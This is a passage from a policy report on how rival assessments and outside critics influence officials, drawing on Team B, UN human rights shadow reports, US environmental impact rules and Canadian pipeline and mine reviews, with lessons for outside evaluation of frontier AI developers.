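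Two of the three outside panels dealt with technical questions (missile accuracy and air defences). Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the third, which dealt with Soviet aims and is the one people usually mean by "Team B". Its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states openly that the organisers chose members known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. They were to decide whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates implied.

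A team chosen and instructed in this way was likely to produce a warning whether or not the threat had grown, so its overall verdict was weak evidence, much like the alarmist's. *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1978) concluded that the panel's composition had "predetermined" the outcome. The committee thought the technical panels had been more useful, because they and the official analysts had debated and learned from each other. It also criticised the intelligence agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate the prestigious members of Team B.

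Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of Team B's members. He argued that the aim was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to ask people who disagreed with them. That is a fair defence of Team B as a source of criticism, and the estimates did have a poor record. In 1966 the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 800 to 1,200 intercontinental missiles by mid-1976, and the actual number was 1,601.

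Team B's own forecasts were worse than its criticism. Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a retrospective published by the CIA, concludes that virtually all of the team's criticisms of the estimate proved wrong. The team expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235. The team also expected a mobile missile defence that never appeared, and it denied that economic problems were holding back Soviet strategic forces, although Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending. Garthoff had worked on intelligence estimates and arms control, so he was not a neutral judge, but anyone can compare the forecasts with what happened.

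Team B's reasoning about submarines shows how an assessor can make a theory impossible to refute. American analysts had found no sign that the Soviet Union had a working system for detecting submarines without relying on sound. In its now declassified report, Team B found this hard to understand given how much the Soviets were spending on the research, and suggested that they might already have deployed such a system. But the failure to find a system was at least weak evidence that none existed, since finding one would have been evidence that it did. Team B had a stronger case when it objected that the agencies had all but ruled out Soviet success for ten years and asked for a review by neutral scientists.

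The agencies' past errors did not reliably predict their later ones. In 1957 they forecast that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had four. They then underestimated the build-up of the 1960s. An official who corrected for that in 1976 by raising the forecasts would have made them worse, because Garthoff reports that even the lowest official forecasts of Soviet warheads from 1978 to 1985 were too high. He thinks the government needed a more imaginative "Team C", since both the agencies and the rival team had missed the possibility that the Soviet Union would weaken and seek disarmament.

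Team B had little direct effect on the estimates, according to Garthoff, who attributes most of the later changes to new evidence such as Soviet missile tests. It probably had more influence on politics. Someone leaked its conclusions to the press, and by 1978 Moynihan could write that its view of Soviet aims had "gone from heresy to respectability". In *Team B*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, two experts later examined whether the outsiders had contributed to America's military build-up in the 1980s. This is hard to establish because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 also strengthened the case for more spending.

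Moynihan wanted to judge rival analysts by how well they predicted and explained events, and Team B did badly on that test. Some of its admirers prefer to judge it by its critique of method. *From the Archives* (2025), from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American defence think tank, argues that American intelligence still makes some of the mistakes Team B described, such as studying each weapons programme in isolation. That may be true. An official can accept a criticism of the official reasoning without accepting the critic's alternative estimate, as the NRC did when it kept fault trees but gave up its figure for overall reactor risk.

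### Audit cards

Team B's report began by disclosing its members' leanings and its twelve-week deadline, which the team considered too short. But the report was secret, so newspaper readers who saw only the leaked conclusions could not see these details. Even public AI evaluations often omit such details.

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard way to supply them, either as a separate document or within the evaluation report. Evaluators would justify their methods, state their assumptions and admit their limitations. They would also report six kinds of context. The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive):

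| Context | What readers should learn | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The aim and scope, and when the findings will be out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access | What the auditors could see, and their time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the auditors were chosen and paid | 0.15 |
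| Review | Who checked the work and how to report errors | 1.10 |

The scores measure how fully a report describes the evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. A report that explained why nobody had reviewed the work could get full marks for review.

Readers need information from the two weakest categories to estimate the likelihood ratio. Access affects how likely the auditors were to notice a danger, while selection and pay affect how likely they were to report what they noticed. Only three of the 20 reports gave any information about integrity, and all three came from developers. The reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute scored zero. METR's 2026 reports disclose much more, including free tokens and redaction terms, so at least METR's score is out of date.

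Audit cards cover the auditors' evaluation experience. They would be more useful if they also listed the auditors' earlier conclusions and whether those proved correct. Even with a complete card, the official still has to judge how much each disclosed fact matters.

### Who has to prove what

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence object that outside evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because it lets development continue until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous. They argue that since experts disagree about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, companies should have to prove that their work is safe before going on. An evaluation that finds nothing may also reassure officials more than it should, because evaluators themselves say they cannot certify a system as safe.

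Who bears the burden of proof depends on what the official will do when the evidence is inconclusive, and that depends on how bad a delay would be compared with the harm. Bayes' rule does not assign the burden. In the invented example, delay was a fifth as bad as the harm, so the chance of danger had to be above 20% to justify delay. If the harm were a hundred times as bad as the delay, any chance above 1% would be enough. The chance was still 6.6% after the developer's assurance, so the official would delay even without a warning, and the developer would have to produce better evidence to get its model released.

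Outside evaluators could supply that evidence. If a careful assessor also found the model safe, the chance of danger would fall to 2.3%, which is still too high. If a second, fully independent assessor agreed, it would fall below 1%. Evaluation can therefore work under either burden of proof, but meeting a strict one requires several good assessments that do not share the same blind spots.

Defenders of evaluation add that legislators, not evaluators, decide who bears the burden of proof. Companies may generally do what the law does not forbid, so anyone who wants stricter rules has to persuade lawmakers, and evidence of dangerous abilities helps. American drug law developed in roughly this way. From 1938, companies had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could sell it if the Food and Drug Administration did not object in time. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe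 birth defects abroad, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked and to get the agency's approval before selling it. The agency's experience of reviewing drugs made the stricter law easier to apply.

The campaigners can reply that the money and talent spent on evaluation might have won such a law sooner. Nobody can test that, but their warning about false reassurance is well founded, especially when a stronger model will replace the one tested within months. That warning is a better reason to put an expiry date on each result than to end evaluation. Even if a law required developers to prove that their models were safe, someone else would still have to judge the proof.

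## Shadow reports and the committees that read them

Most officials have no duty to read anything a critic sends them. United Nations human rights committees are an exception. They regularly receive reports that contradict a government's account, and they question the government in public about those reports. Governments still ignore most of what the committees recommend.

### From the state's report to the follow-up

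A state that ratifies one of the main UN human rights treaties agrees to report regularly on how it is carrying the treaty out. Each treaty has a committee of experts, known as a treaty body, that reads the reports. The members are unpaid, and the states that have joined the treaty elect them. APT's *Alternative reporting to the Committee against Torture* (2013), a guide from the Association for the Prevention of Torture, sets out the usual order of events under the Convention against Torture. Outside groups can intervene at almost every step:

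1. The state reports one year after ratification and then every four years. Some governments consult non-governmental groups while drafting, which gives the groups a chance to get a problem into the official text.
2. The committee sends the state a list of questions, and the state answers in writing. A group that writes to the committee early enough can get it to ask about something the government left out.
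3. Groups submit their shadow reports. Those that have done so can brief the committee in private the day before the hearing, according to OMCT, the World Organisation Against Torture. They can use the briefing to rebut the state's written answers.
4. The committee questions the state's delegation in public. The groups can't take part, but members can put the groups' evidence to the officials.
5. The committee publishes its concluding observations, which contain criticisms and recommendations. A group does best here if the committee turns its complaint into a recommendation specific enough to check.
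6. The committee asks the state to report within a year on a few of the recommendations. Groups can send their own account of what the state has done.

The last step, follow-up, is fairly new. The Committee against Torture started its follow-up procedure in May 2003 (UN Committee against Torture, *Follow-up on Conclusions and Recommendations on States Parties Reports*, 2006). *The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2020) describes a shorter procedure that some committees now also offer, in which the committee sends its questions first and the state's answers count as its report. Early submissions matter more under this procedure because the committee's questions determine what the official report covers.

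Takata (2024) recounts in *Dissecting Stakeholder Participation in UN Human Rights Treaty Body Activities* that in the committees' early years, members could deal with non-governmental groups only unofficially and avoided naming their documents. Members from the Soviet bloc also kept the committees from passing judgment on individual states throughout the 1980s. Both restrictions ended after the Cold War.

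### The United States before the Committee against Torture

The United States submitted its second report under the torture convention in May 2005, more than three years late and a year after photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq became public. The government wrote that it unequivocally opposed torture and that no circumstances could justify it.

Amnesty International (2006) sent the committee a supplementary briefing on 3 May 2006, two days before the hearing began. It alleged widespread torture and ill-treatment in American custody abroad, and complained that the heaviest sentence for a torture-related death in custody had been five months.

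The committee asked about waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a prisoner's face to make him feel he is drowning. The delegation replied that the Army Field Manual did not list the technique, so it "was not permitted for detainees under Department of Defense control", according to the summary by UN Geneva (2006). This answer was accurate but did not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, whose director confirmed in 2008 that the agency had waterboarded three prisoners in 2002 and 2003.

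In *Conclusions and recommendations of the Committee against Torture* (2006), adopted on 17 and 18 May, the UN committee told the United States to give up any interrogation technique that amounted to torture or cruel treatment, including waterboarding, wherever it had effective control of detainees. That wording covered the agency as well as the army. The committee also criticised lenient sentences for abuse, including some of less than a year where detainees had died. Amnesty had made this complaint, but another group, Human Rights First, had published the same five-month figure in February. The committee probably relied on the groups' evidence, but its text does not show which group's.

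The committee also recommended that the United States register everyone it detained, as a safeguard against torture. The government replied that the convention "has no provision requiring the registration of prisoners" and that American authorities generally kept appropriate records anyway. This reply ranks barely above the lowest grade of uptake. It also doesn't address whether registration would help prevent torture, which it could do even if the convention doesn't require it.

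American policy did change later, but a law, a court ruling and the 2008 election explain the changes better than the committee's recommendations do. Congress passed a law on the treatment of detainees in December 2005, and in June 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that basic protections of the Geneva Conventions applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda. The army expressly banned waterboarding in a new manual that September, and in January 2009 President Barack Obama ordered the CIA to follow that manual. He also ordered the closure of the prison at Guantánamo Bay, which the committee had called for, but Congress blocked it.

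### How much committees take from shadow reports

Individual cases show that a committee can include points from a shadow report in its conclusions. Creamer and Simmons describe a case in Ecuador, where a local foundation that works with victims of violence contradicted the government's 2009 report by detailing ill-treatment in detention. The Committee against Torture included the discrepancies in its concluding observations.

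It is harder to say how often this happens. Some researchers have compared the wording of groups' recommendations with the committees' conclusions. Takata objects that a match may be a coincidence, since members also read other sources and earlier reviews of the same country. She instead counted how often members of three committees openly cited a submission while questioning states.

Members did this fairly rarely. They often referred only to "credible reports" or "reliable sources", and they usually cited non-governmental groups collectively when they cited them at all. They were more willing to name national human rights institutions, which are official bodies with a legal mandate to monitor rights in their own country. Takata's method avoids false matches, but it must miss many cases in which a member used a group's evidence without mentioning the group. The two methods err in opposite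 directions, so neither gives a reliable rate.

Takata approves of citing groups collectively, because naming a single one could expose it to reprisals or start an argument about its reliability. She thinks committee members can rely on the groups' information when several accounts agree. That is sensible only if the groups investigated separately, and they may not have done so for the five-month sentence.

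Takata also studied how the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty on civil and political rights, revised two of its general comments. General comments explain what a treaty article requires of every state.

| General comment | Submissions from states | Times members cited them | Submissions from non-governmental groups | Times members cited them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to life | 23 | 248 | 107 | 104 |
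| Peaceful assembly | 25 | 89 | 55 | 176 |

She concludes that members treated states and groups equally. The second row supports this, with three to four citations per submission for both. In the first row, though, members cited each state's submission about eleven times as often as each group's. Members may also cite a submission to reject it, so the counts measure attention better than agreement.

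Governments complain that the committees trust shadow reports too readily. In an internal briefing, New Zealand's Ministry of Women's Affairs objected that one committee had given undue weight to groups' criticism "without any supporting evidence". The ministry had an obvious interest in saying so, but the committees cannot investigate facts themselves. Groups can weaken the complaint by attaching documents and explaining their methods.

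### Whether governments act

Krommendijk (2015), in *The domestic effectiveness of international human rights monitoring in established democracies*, studied what the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland did with six UN committees' recommendations from the mid-1990s. He chose these countries because he expected the procedure to work well there. He examined government papers, parliamentary records and other documents, and interviewed 175 people, including officials, campaigners and judges. He counted a recommendation as effective only if it had contributed to a change that would not otherwise have happened. He took a minister's explicit reference to the committee as evidence of this, and a policy announced before the recommendation as evidence against it.

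Over 900 of more than 1,000 recommendations had no effect. Krommendijk found 74 measures that governments had taken at least partly because of the committees. Many of the failed recommendations were so vague that a government could say it was already complying. Governments rejected others outright, such as calls for New Zealand to stop its police from using tasers.

Krommendijk tested two explanations for the successes. One was that governments listen to committees they respect. The other was that recommendations work when people inside the country campaign for them. The figures for four of the committees show why he preferred the second:

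| Committee | Recommendations | Effective | Officials' opinion of the committee | Domestic campaigning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights of the Child | 401 | 33 (8%) | Poor | Most of the six |
| Against Torture | 109 | 9 (8%) | Better in New Zealand and Finland | Much less |
| Human Rights Committee | 109 | 4 (4%) | Best of the six | Almost none |
| Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | 185 | 0 | Poor | Very little |

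Officials thought the Human Rights Committee the most professional of the six but carried out few of its recommendations. Some Dutch officials considered the children's committee tendentious. Even so, children's groups in all three countries were well organised and used its recommendations in their lobbying.

But the table does not fully support Krommendijk's explanation. The torture committee's recommendations succeeded as often as the children's committee's, with much less campaigning behind them. Krommendijk treats the torture committee as a partial exception because officials respected its technical approach and some wanted to learn from it. The committee had only nine successes, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, and the comparison is weak evidence either way. Children's rights are also relatively uncontroversial, which could make campaigns easier to organise and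 governments more willing to act.

The histories of particular reforms are better evidence. The children's committee criticised New Zealand in 1997 for letting parents use physical force to discipline their children, but the law did not change. The committee repeated the recommendation in October 2003. Three days later Sue Bradford, a Green member of parliament, announced a bill to remove the legal defence for such parents, and said the committee had prompted her. Children's organisations that had campaigned on the issue since before 1997 advised her. Parliament passed the law in 2007, against strong opposition from Christian groups and much of the public.

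The committee had made the same request twice, but it succeeded only when a legislator took it up. A government can easily ignore a committee in Geneva that few voters have heard of, but a member of parliament with a bill is harder to ignore. The committee also gave Bradford and her supporters the endorsement of an outside body. A group that gets its point into a committee's conclusions can then quote the committee at home instead of its own report. Congressman Udall played a similar part for the critics of the Reactor Safety Study when he took their doubts to the regulator.

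Support from allies does not always change policy. Campaigners in all three countries often cited the committees when arguing about asylum, but governments still refused to change course. An easy change may not need allies. A Dutch official used a recommendation to get life imprisonment for minors abolished, which was easy because Dutch courts had never imposed it.

Creamer and Simmons are more optimistic about the procedure as a whole. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), they used data on states' reports to the torture committee and found that the reporting process reduced torture and inhumane treatment. Their 2020 article adds that states do better the more often they take part, and that states that report start out with no better records than states that don't. The similar starting records make it less likely that well-behaved states simply report more. But a government may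 start reporting because it already plans to reform, which would produce the same pattern.

Creamer and Simmons looked for ways reporting could have this effect. They found that non-governmental groups were submitting more shadow reports per state report than before, and that coverage in Latin American newspapers peaked in the year of a review. Both findings are consistent with domestic pressure, but the researchers did not test whether the shadow reports or the coverage caused the improvements.

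Their results and Krommendijk's can both be right. He traced individual recommendations in three countries that already had good records, while they measured the cumulative effect of reporting in many countries, including some where torture was far more common. Neither study isolates what the shadow reports contributed.

### Late reports, reprisals and false friends

The four-year cycle is mostly not followed in practice. The torture convention had 174 member states in May 2024, and the committee had considered 16 reports in the previous year, according to UN Committee against Torture (2024). At that rate, it would review each state about once every eleven years. If every state reported on time, the committee would need to review more than 40 reports a year. Budget cuts have made the backlog harder to clear, and the children's committee has stopped its follow-up for lack of resources.

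Bangladesh joined the torture convention in 1998 and submitted its first report in 2019, about twenty years late. A year after the committee reviewed that report, the Bangladeshi human rights group Odhikar and other organisations complained in their *Civil Society Joint Alternative Follow-up Report* that the government had not acted on the committee's recommendations. In 2023 a court sentenced two of Odhikar's leaders to two years in prison over an earlier report on killings by the security forces. A higher court acquitted them in 2024, after the government had fallen.

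When a state does not report at all, the committees partly make up for it by considering shadow reports anyway, so a state can't shut out its critics just by failing to report. The committees have no comparable remedy for groups that a government sets up or controls, which can submit flattering reports under an independent-sounding name. An international accreditation process examines the independence of national human rights institutions, but Takata points out that non-governmental groups have no central equivalent. Committee members have to work out for themselves who is behind each report.

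The committees may not be entirely independent either. Member states fund the UN, and the United States has been the largest contributor. From 2002 to 2017, the torture committee tended to criticise countries less if they voted with the United States in the General Assembly. This does not prove that members were trying to please a donor, but a critic of an American ally might reasonably worry about it.

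A committee cannot punish a state that ignores it, because its recommendations are not legally binding. Courts can sometimes give its recommendations more force. After 107 suspected gang members died in a Honduran prison, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered reparations, including changes to the criminal law that three UN committees had recommended. But a court can do this only if it has jurisdiction and someone brings a case.

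### The shadow report to the US Senate

AI critics have used the term "shadow report" without following the procedure behind it. In May 2024 four American senators, led by Chuck Schumer, published a roadmap for AI policy after holding nine closed forums with executives, researchers and campaigners. They proposed that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research and development, and left most of the regulatory detail to Senate committees.

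The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry's power, and other groups responded the same month with their *Shadow Report to the US Senate AI Policy Roadmap*. They objected that the industry had too much influence over the process. They also argued that the senators were offering companies public money while postponing enforceable rules, and were paying too little attention to existing harms such as discrimination and the surveillance of workers.

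Much of the shadow report was a dispute about priorities, so it was only partly a counter-assessment. A report offering rival measurements could also have been ignored, because the senators were an informal working group and no rule required them or any Senate committee to read the shadow report, hold a hearing on it or reply.

Reviews of developers' risk reports are in much the same position. METR publishes its reviews, but no public body has the ongoing responsibility of comparing them with the developers' own reports and deciding which are more convincing. That body should probably not be made up of developers. In the UN's Universal Periodic Review, governments review one another, and *Advancing, Retreating or Stepping on Each Other's Toes?* found that this gives non-governmental groups fewer opportunities to influence the recommendations than the expert committees do.

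AI also lacks a public hearing where someone questions both sides. Anthropic's public statement about its research speed-up, like the American delegation's answer about waterboarding, was accurate but incomplete. An informed questioner could have asked how close the private estimate was to a factor of two. A legal duty to reply would help, though a company can satisfy it in writing without facing follow-up questions.

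A fixed cycle would stop developers from choosing when to face review. Four years would be far too long for AI, since a developer may replace its best model within months. Reviews twice a year would be more useful, and manageable because there are so few frontier developers. Five companies would need ten reviews a year, fewer than the torture committee completes. But whoever reads the shadow reports would need unredacted evidence, which UN committees rarely get from governments.

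Follow-up currently depends on whether an evaluator returns and what it is allowed to examine. A permanent review body could ask every developer after six months what it had done about each serious finding, and publish the answers beside the evaluator's account. Proposals for oversight bodies differ on who should do this. Whoever does it will also need allies who can impose consequences on developers that ignore findings, such as legislators, large customers and the developers' own employees.

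## Alternative environmental impact statements and the duty to answer

A UN committee can question a government about a shadow report, but it can do little about a bad answer. By contrast, for almost fifty years, US federal environmental rules required an agency to reply in writing to serious criticism before it approved a project, and a judge could undo the approval if the agency had not replied or its reply made no sense. Opponents with a rival study could therefore get an answer even from a reluctant agency.

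### How American agencies had to reply

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects they build, fund or approve. An agency that has studied and disclosed the damage can go ahead with a harmful project unless another law forbids it. From 1978, regulations issued by the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, set out the steps for these studies.

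Suppose a company wants a federal permit for a copper mine, and people downstream expect it to pollute their river. The agency announces that it will prepare an impact statement and asks the public what the statement should cover. It then publishes a draft that predicts the effects of the mine and of the alternatives, including not building it. Under the 1978 rules, the public had at least 45 days to comment. The residents could use that time to submit their own study, which might predict far more acid in the river than the draft did.

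The agency had to respond in the final statement by changing the plan, redoing its analysis, correcting its facts or explaining why the residents' study justified none of these. The rules required the final statement to discuss any responsible opposing view that the draft had not adequately covered, and to give the agency's response. Because the rule covered only responsible views, agencies could ignore crank theories, but they could not omit a competent hydrologist's view just because they disagreed with it.

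The agency could issue its decision 30 days after it published the final statement, and the residents could then sue. A judge would leave the question of how much acid would reach the river to the agency, and rule only on whether it had looked at that question seriously and given sensible reasons for its answer. If the agency had ignored the residents' study, the judge could cancel the permit and send the matter back. The agency might grant the same permit again, but the delay could be long and expensive, so both the agency and the company had a reason to deal with the study properly the first time.

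In 2003 a federal appeals court ruled against the Forest Service for failing to disclose or answer a scientific objection in its final environmental impact statement. The service had adopted new guidelines for national forests in Arizona and New Mexico, assuming that the northern goshawk, a bird of prey, can live in many kinds of forest. Critics had argued that it depends on mature, dense forest. The court did not decide who was right about the goshawk.

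### What remains since 2025

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the Council on Environmental Quality to propose withdrawing its regulations. The council's interim rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), published on 25 February, withdrew them effective 11 April and invited comments until 27 March. The council received more than 108,000 comments, according to Eos' *Plan to End NEPA’s “Regulatory Reign of Terror” Is Finalized*. Its final rule, published under the same title in January 2026, answered the comments and changed nothing. The law firm Pillsbury reports that no comment altered the council's view that it had no authority to bind other agencies. If that view is correct, arguing that the regulations were useful could not have saved them. But the council also asked for comments only after it had written the rule, when it was least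 likely to change its mind.

The act is still in force, as ENR's *Trump White House Rules to Implement NEPA Reviews Are Officially Rescinded* (2026) notes, and each agency now follows its own procedures. Since 2023 the act has required agencies to ask the public for relevant studies when they announce an impact statement. But the Interior Department, which manages much of the country's federal land, no longer requires its bureaus to publish a draft for comment. Without a draft, the residents in the example would have to criticise a forecast they had not seen, and their hydrologist could not point out a mistake in the agency's calculation in time to affect the decision.

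The duty to deal with opposing views may outlive the regulations, because courts enforced it before the regulations existed. In 1971 an appeals court held that the act itself requires an impact statement to acknowledge responsible scientific opposition. The case concerned an underground nuclear test planned for the Alaskan island of Amchitka. The Supreme Court still voted four to three against stopping the test, and the government set off the bomb that November.

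A newer Supreme Court decision makes the duty harder to enforce. The Surface Transportation Board, a federal regulator, had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. Its impact statement was more than 3,600 pages long, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Restores Agency Deference In NEPA Reviews* (2025). Environmental groups and a Colorado county sued, and an appeals court ruled that the board should have studied the extra oil drilling at one end of the route and the extra refining at the other.

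On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that the appeals court should have deferred substantially to the board, which did not have to study the effects of projects separate in time or place from the railway. Law Week Colorado's *Supreme Court Reinstates Approval of Uinta Basin Railway* explains that this deference extends to how much detail a statement needs. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that even when a statement is unlawful, a judge need not always suspend the approval while the agency fixes it.

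In the copper mine example, the agency would still have to deal sensibly with a study of acid from the mine itself, but it could probably ignore a study of pollution from a separate smelter that processed the ore. A judge would also be more willing to accept a thin answer, and might leave the permit in force even after finding a fault, so the agency would have less to lose by answering badly. There is a case for the ruling, since nobody can study everything, and opponents who can always find one more missing detail can delay a useful project for years. But deference also helps agencies whose answers are poor, not only those whose answers are good but incomplete.

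### Oil tankers in Burrard Inlet

Canada's Trans Mountain pipeline shows what happens when a court does send a decision back. In December 2013 its owner, then part of the American company Kinder Morgan, applied to expand the line, which runs from Alberta to the Pacific coast at Burnaby, next to Vancouver. The expansion would raise capacity from 300,000 to 890,000 barrels a day and the number of tankers loading at Burnaby from about five to 34 a month. The Tsleil-Waututh Nation, a First Nation of about 500 people, has its main community across Burrard Inlet from the terminal.

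The Tsleil-Waututh Nation's *Assessment of the Trans Mountain Pipeline and Tanker Expansion Proposal* (2015) combined the nation's own law and knowledge with five expert reports it had commissioned. It concluded that crews could recover less than half of any spilled oil even in ideal conditions, and that a large spill could kill up to 500,000 birds and expose more than a million people to toxic fumes. The assessment recommended that the nation continue to withhold its support.

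Gunton and Broadbent (2015), in *An Assessment of Spill Risk for the Trans Mountain Expansion Project*, examined how likely spills were. They compared the company's analysis with seven standards of good practice, found that it met none of them, and listed 27 major weaknesses. One was that it did not clearly communicate the chance of a spill over the life of the project. The company expected a tanker spill of any size once every 46 to 284 years, depending on the safety measures. If the chance of a spill in any one year is 1 in T, the chance of at least one in 50 years is:

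1 − (1 − 1/T)^50

That gives 16% when T is 284 and 67% when T is 46. "Once in 284 years" sounds remote, but the same estimate means about a one in six chance over 50 years. Gunton and Broadbent then set the company's figures beside two other models:

| Estimate | Spills it counts | Chance over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Company, with extra safety measures | Any size | 16% |
| Company, without them | Any size | 67% |
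| Vessel traffic model | More than 6,290 barrels | 58% to 70% |
| US government spill model | 1,000 barrels or more | 87% to 98% |

They called the 16% figure an unreliable outlier. They had good reason to doubt it, partly because the company used accident data that left out many incidents. But they acknowledged that the methods were too different for a direct comparison. Their estimate of a 99% chance of some spill from the whole project included pipeline leaks, which can be small.

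The National Energy Board, the federal regulator, recommended approval in May 2016. It accepted that a large tanker spill would do significant harm but thought one unlikely, and it gave the worst case a very low probability. The nation's assessment gave the worst case a 29% chance over fifty years, according to the Times Colonist's *Kinder Morgan underestimates risks of pipeline expansion*. Small spills can be likely while disasters are rare, so the board and the nation could both have been right about spills in general, but not about the worst case. In a further report for the nation, dated 25 November, Gunton (2016) complained that the board had failed to consider evidence that tanker spills were likely. The federal cabinet approved the pipeline four days later.

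Tankers have been sailing from the expanded terminal since May 2024, but it is too early to tell whose forecast was better. Even if the 98% estimate is correct, the chance of no such spill in the first two and a half years was about 82%.

### Why the court cancelled the first approval

The Federal Court of Appeal cancelled the approval in August 2018 on two grounds (*Tsleil-Waututh Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)*). The first was that the board had unjustifiably left tanker traffic out of its definition of the project. The board had studied tankers separately and found that they would probably do significant harm to an endangered population of killer whales. But because tankers were not part of the project as defined, the board could still conclude that the project was unlikely to cause significant harm, and it recommended approval without specific measures to protect the whales.

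The other ground was Canada's failure to consult Indigenous peoples properly in the last months before the decision. Its officials mostly took notes. They wrongly believed that they could not depart from the board's findings and that the cabinet could not add its own conditions. When the Tsleil-Waututh raised the dangers of tanker traffic, they received what the court called a "generic and vague response" about improvements over the next few years.

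The nation's assessment contributed less to this victory than readers might expect from its length. The court did not rule on the spill figures, and it rejected most of the other complaints about the board's work. The argument about the project's definition was legal and needed no spill model. The assessment helped on consultation because it set out specific findings, and the court could see that officials had not answered them. But the consultation argument may not have needed a large technical study either. Coldwater, another First Nation, won on the same ground because officials would not discuss moving the route away from the aquifer that supplies its drinking water.

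The board then reconsidered the project with tankers included. It found that the project was likely to do significant harm to killer whales and proposed measures to reduce the harm. It again disagreed with the nation's experts about the likelihood of a major spill and how much oil crews could recover, and it considered the risks justified. The cabinet approved the pipeline for a second time on 18 June 2019, when the Canadian government already owned it.

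In *Coldwater First Nation v. Canada* (2020), the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the second approval. The judges said their role was not to act as "an academy of science", and held that Canada had considered the nation's experts and was entitled to disagree with them. The duty to consult did not give the nation a veto. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear an appeal. According to Indigenous Watchdog, the nation's chief, Leah George-Wilson, said the result reduced consultation to "a purely procedural requirement".

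Her complaint has some merit, but the second consultation was better than the first. In April 2019, experts from both sides held a long technical discussion about how diluted bitumen, the heavy oil the pipeline carries, behaves in water, and they agreed to study it further together. Canada also offered to model spills jointly at a site one of the nation's experts had requested, but the nation declined. The nation could fairly object that research done after an approval comes too late to inform it, but the modelling might have narrowed the dispute.

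The government was slow to share its own scientists' reviews of the rival reports. The Tsleil-Waututh received them on 31 May 2019, less than three weeks before the approval, and the neighbouring Squamish Nation on 10 June, after consultation had ended. Both nations alleged that someone had altered the reviews to support the government's position, but the court found no evidence of misconduct. Still, critics can't correct a reviewer's mistake if they see the review only after discussion has ended, so a duty to answer should include a deadline for showing them any review of their work.

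### Eighty-nine recommendations

The Stó:lō, whose communities lie along the lower Fraser River, had more visible success with a different kind of study. They consulted more than 200 community members and made 89 recommendations for reducing the pipeline's effects. Trans Mountain had told the board that the project area contained no plant-gathering areas or habitation sites, but the Stó:lō mapped several gathering sites and three habitation sites inside the pipeline corridor.

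The board adopted none of the study's 89 recommendations in its conditions, and Trans Mountain's fisheries manager had still not seen the study a year after the company received it. After the 2018 ruling, the company added Stó:lō cultural sites to its route maps and changed its plans at Lightning Rock, a spiritual and burial site. It also agreed to hire a monitor chosen by the communities. The cabinet changed the conditions of approval to make the company's promises to the communities binding.

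These are changed safeguards, the third of the four grades of uptake, and they match specific points in the study. The communities still went back to court in 2019 because they thought Canada had not done enough. But officials could accept many of their requests and still build the pipeline, whereas the Tsleil-Waututh wanted them to abandon it. A counter-assessor who opposes a project outright may therefore get more from a study that also lists the changes needed if the project goes ahead. The risk is that officials will adopt the list and treat the main objection as settled.

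### The Ajax mine

The official decision on the Ajax mine matched the recommendation of a rival study. KGHM Ajax Mining wanted to dig an open-pit copper and gold mine near Kamloops in British Columbia. In July 2015 the Stk'emlúpsemc te Secwépemc Nation (SSN), which represents two local First Nations, began its own assessment. According to MiningWatch Canada, a campaign group that welcomed the result, the SSN's review panel concluded that the mine would destroy part of Jacko Lake and Peterson Creek, an area sacred to the SSN. On 4 March 2017, while the official assessment was paused, the SSN announced that it did not consent to the mine, as CFJC Today's *Stk’emlúpsemc the Secwépmec Nation decides against KGHM Ajax Project* (2017) reported. British Columbia refused the mine a certificate that December.

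At the same time, the federal environment minister found that the mine would probably do significant harm to Indigenous heritage and traditional land use. The Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency's news release *Ajax Mine Project* (2017) said her decision was "also informed by" the SSN's assessment. That suggests the assessment had some influence, but it does not show what she would have decided without it.

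She might well have decided the same. The province's own assessment office had recommended refusal, according to a Green party statement quoted by the Wilderness Committee, and the Kamloops city council had twice voted against the mine. British Columbia had also changed government in July 2017. The SSN had been claiming title to the land in court since 2015, so approval without its consent would have carried legal and political risks.

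The assessment probably contributed most on heritage and traditional use, and the minister based her finding on effects in those areas. The SSN knew more about both than any official or consultant. The Tsleil-Waututh had no such advantage in forecasting spills, because the company and the government had their own experts on tanker accidents.

### Better reasons, same decision

The cases suggest that a duty to answer improves the reasons officials give more reliably than it changes their decisions. After the court's ruling on Trans Mountain, the board stated openly that the project would harm killer whales, officials discussed the evidence with the nation's experts, and the company accepted stricter conditions, but Canada still built the pipeline. Ajax is at most a partial exception, since the officials there seem to have agreed with the critics without a court's involvement.

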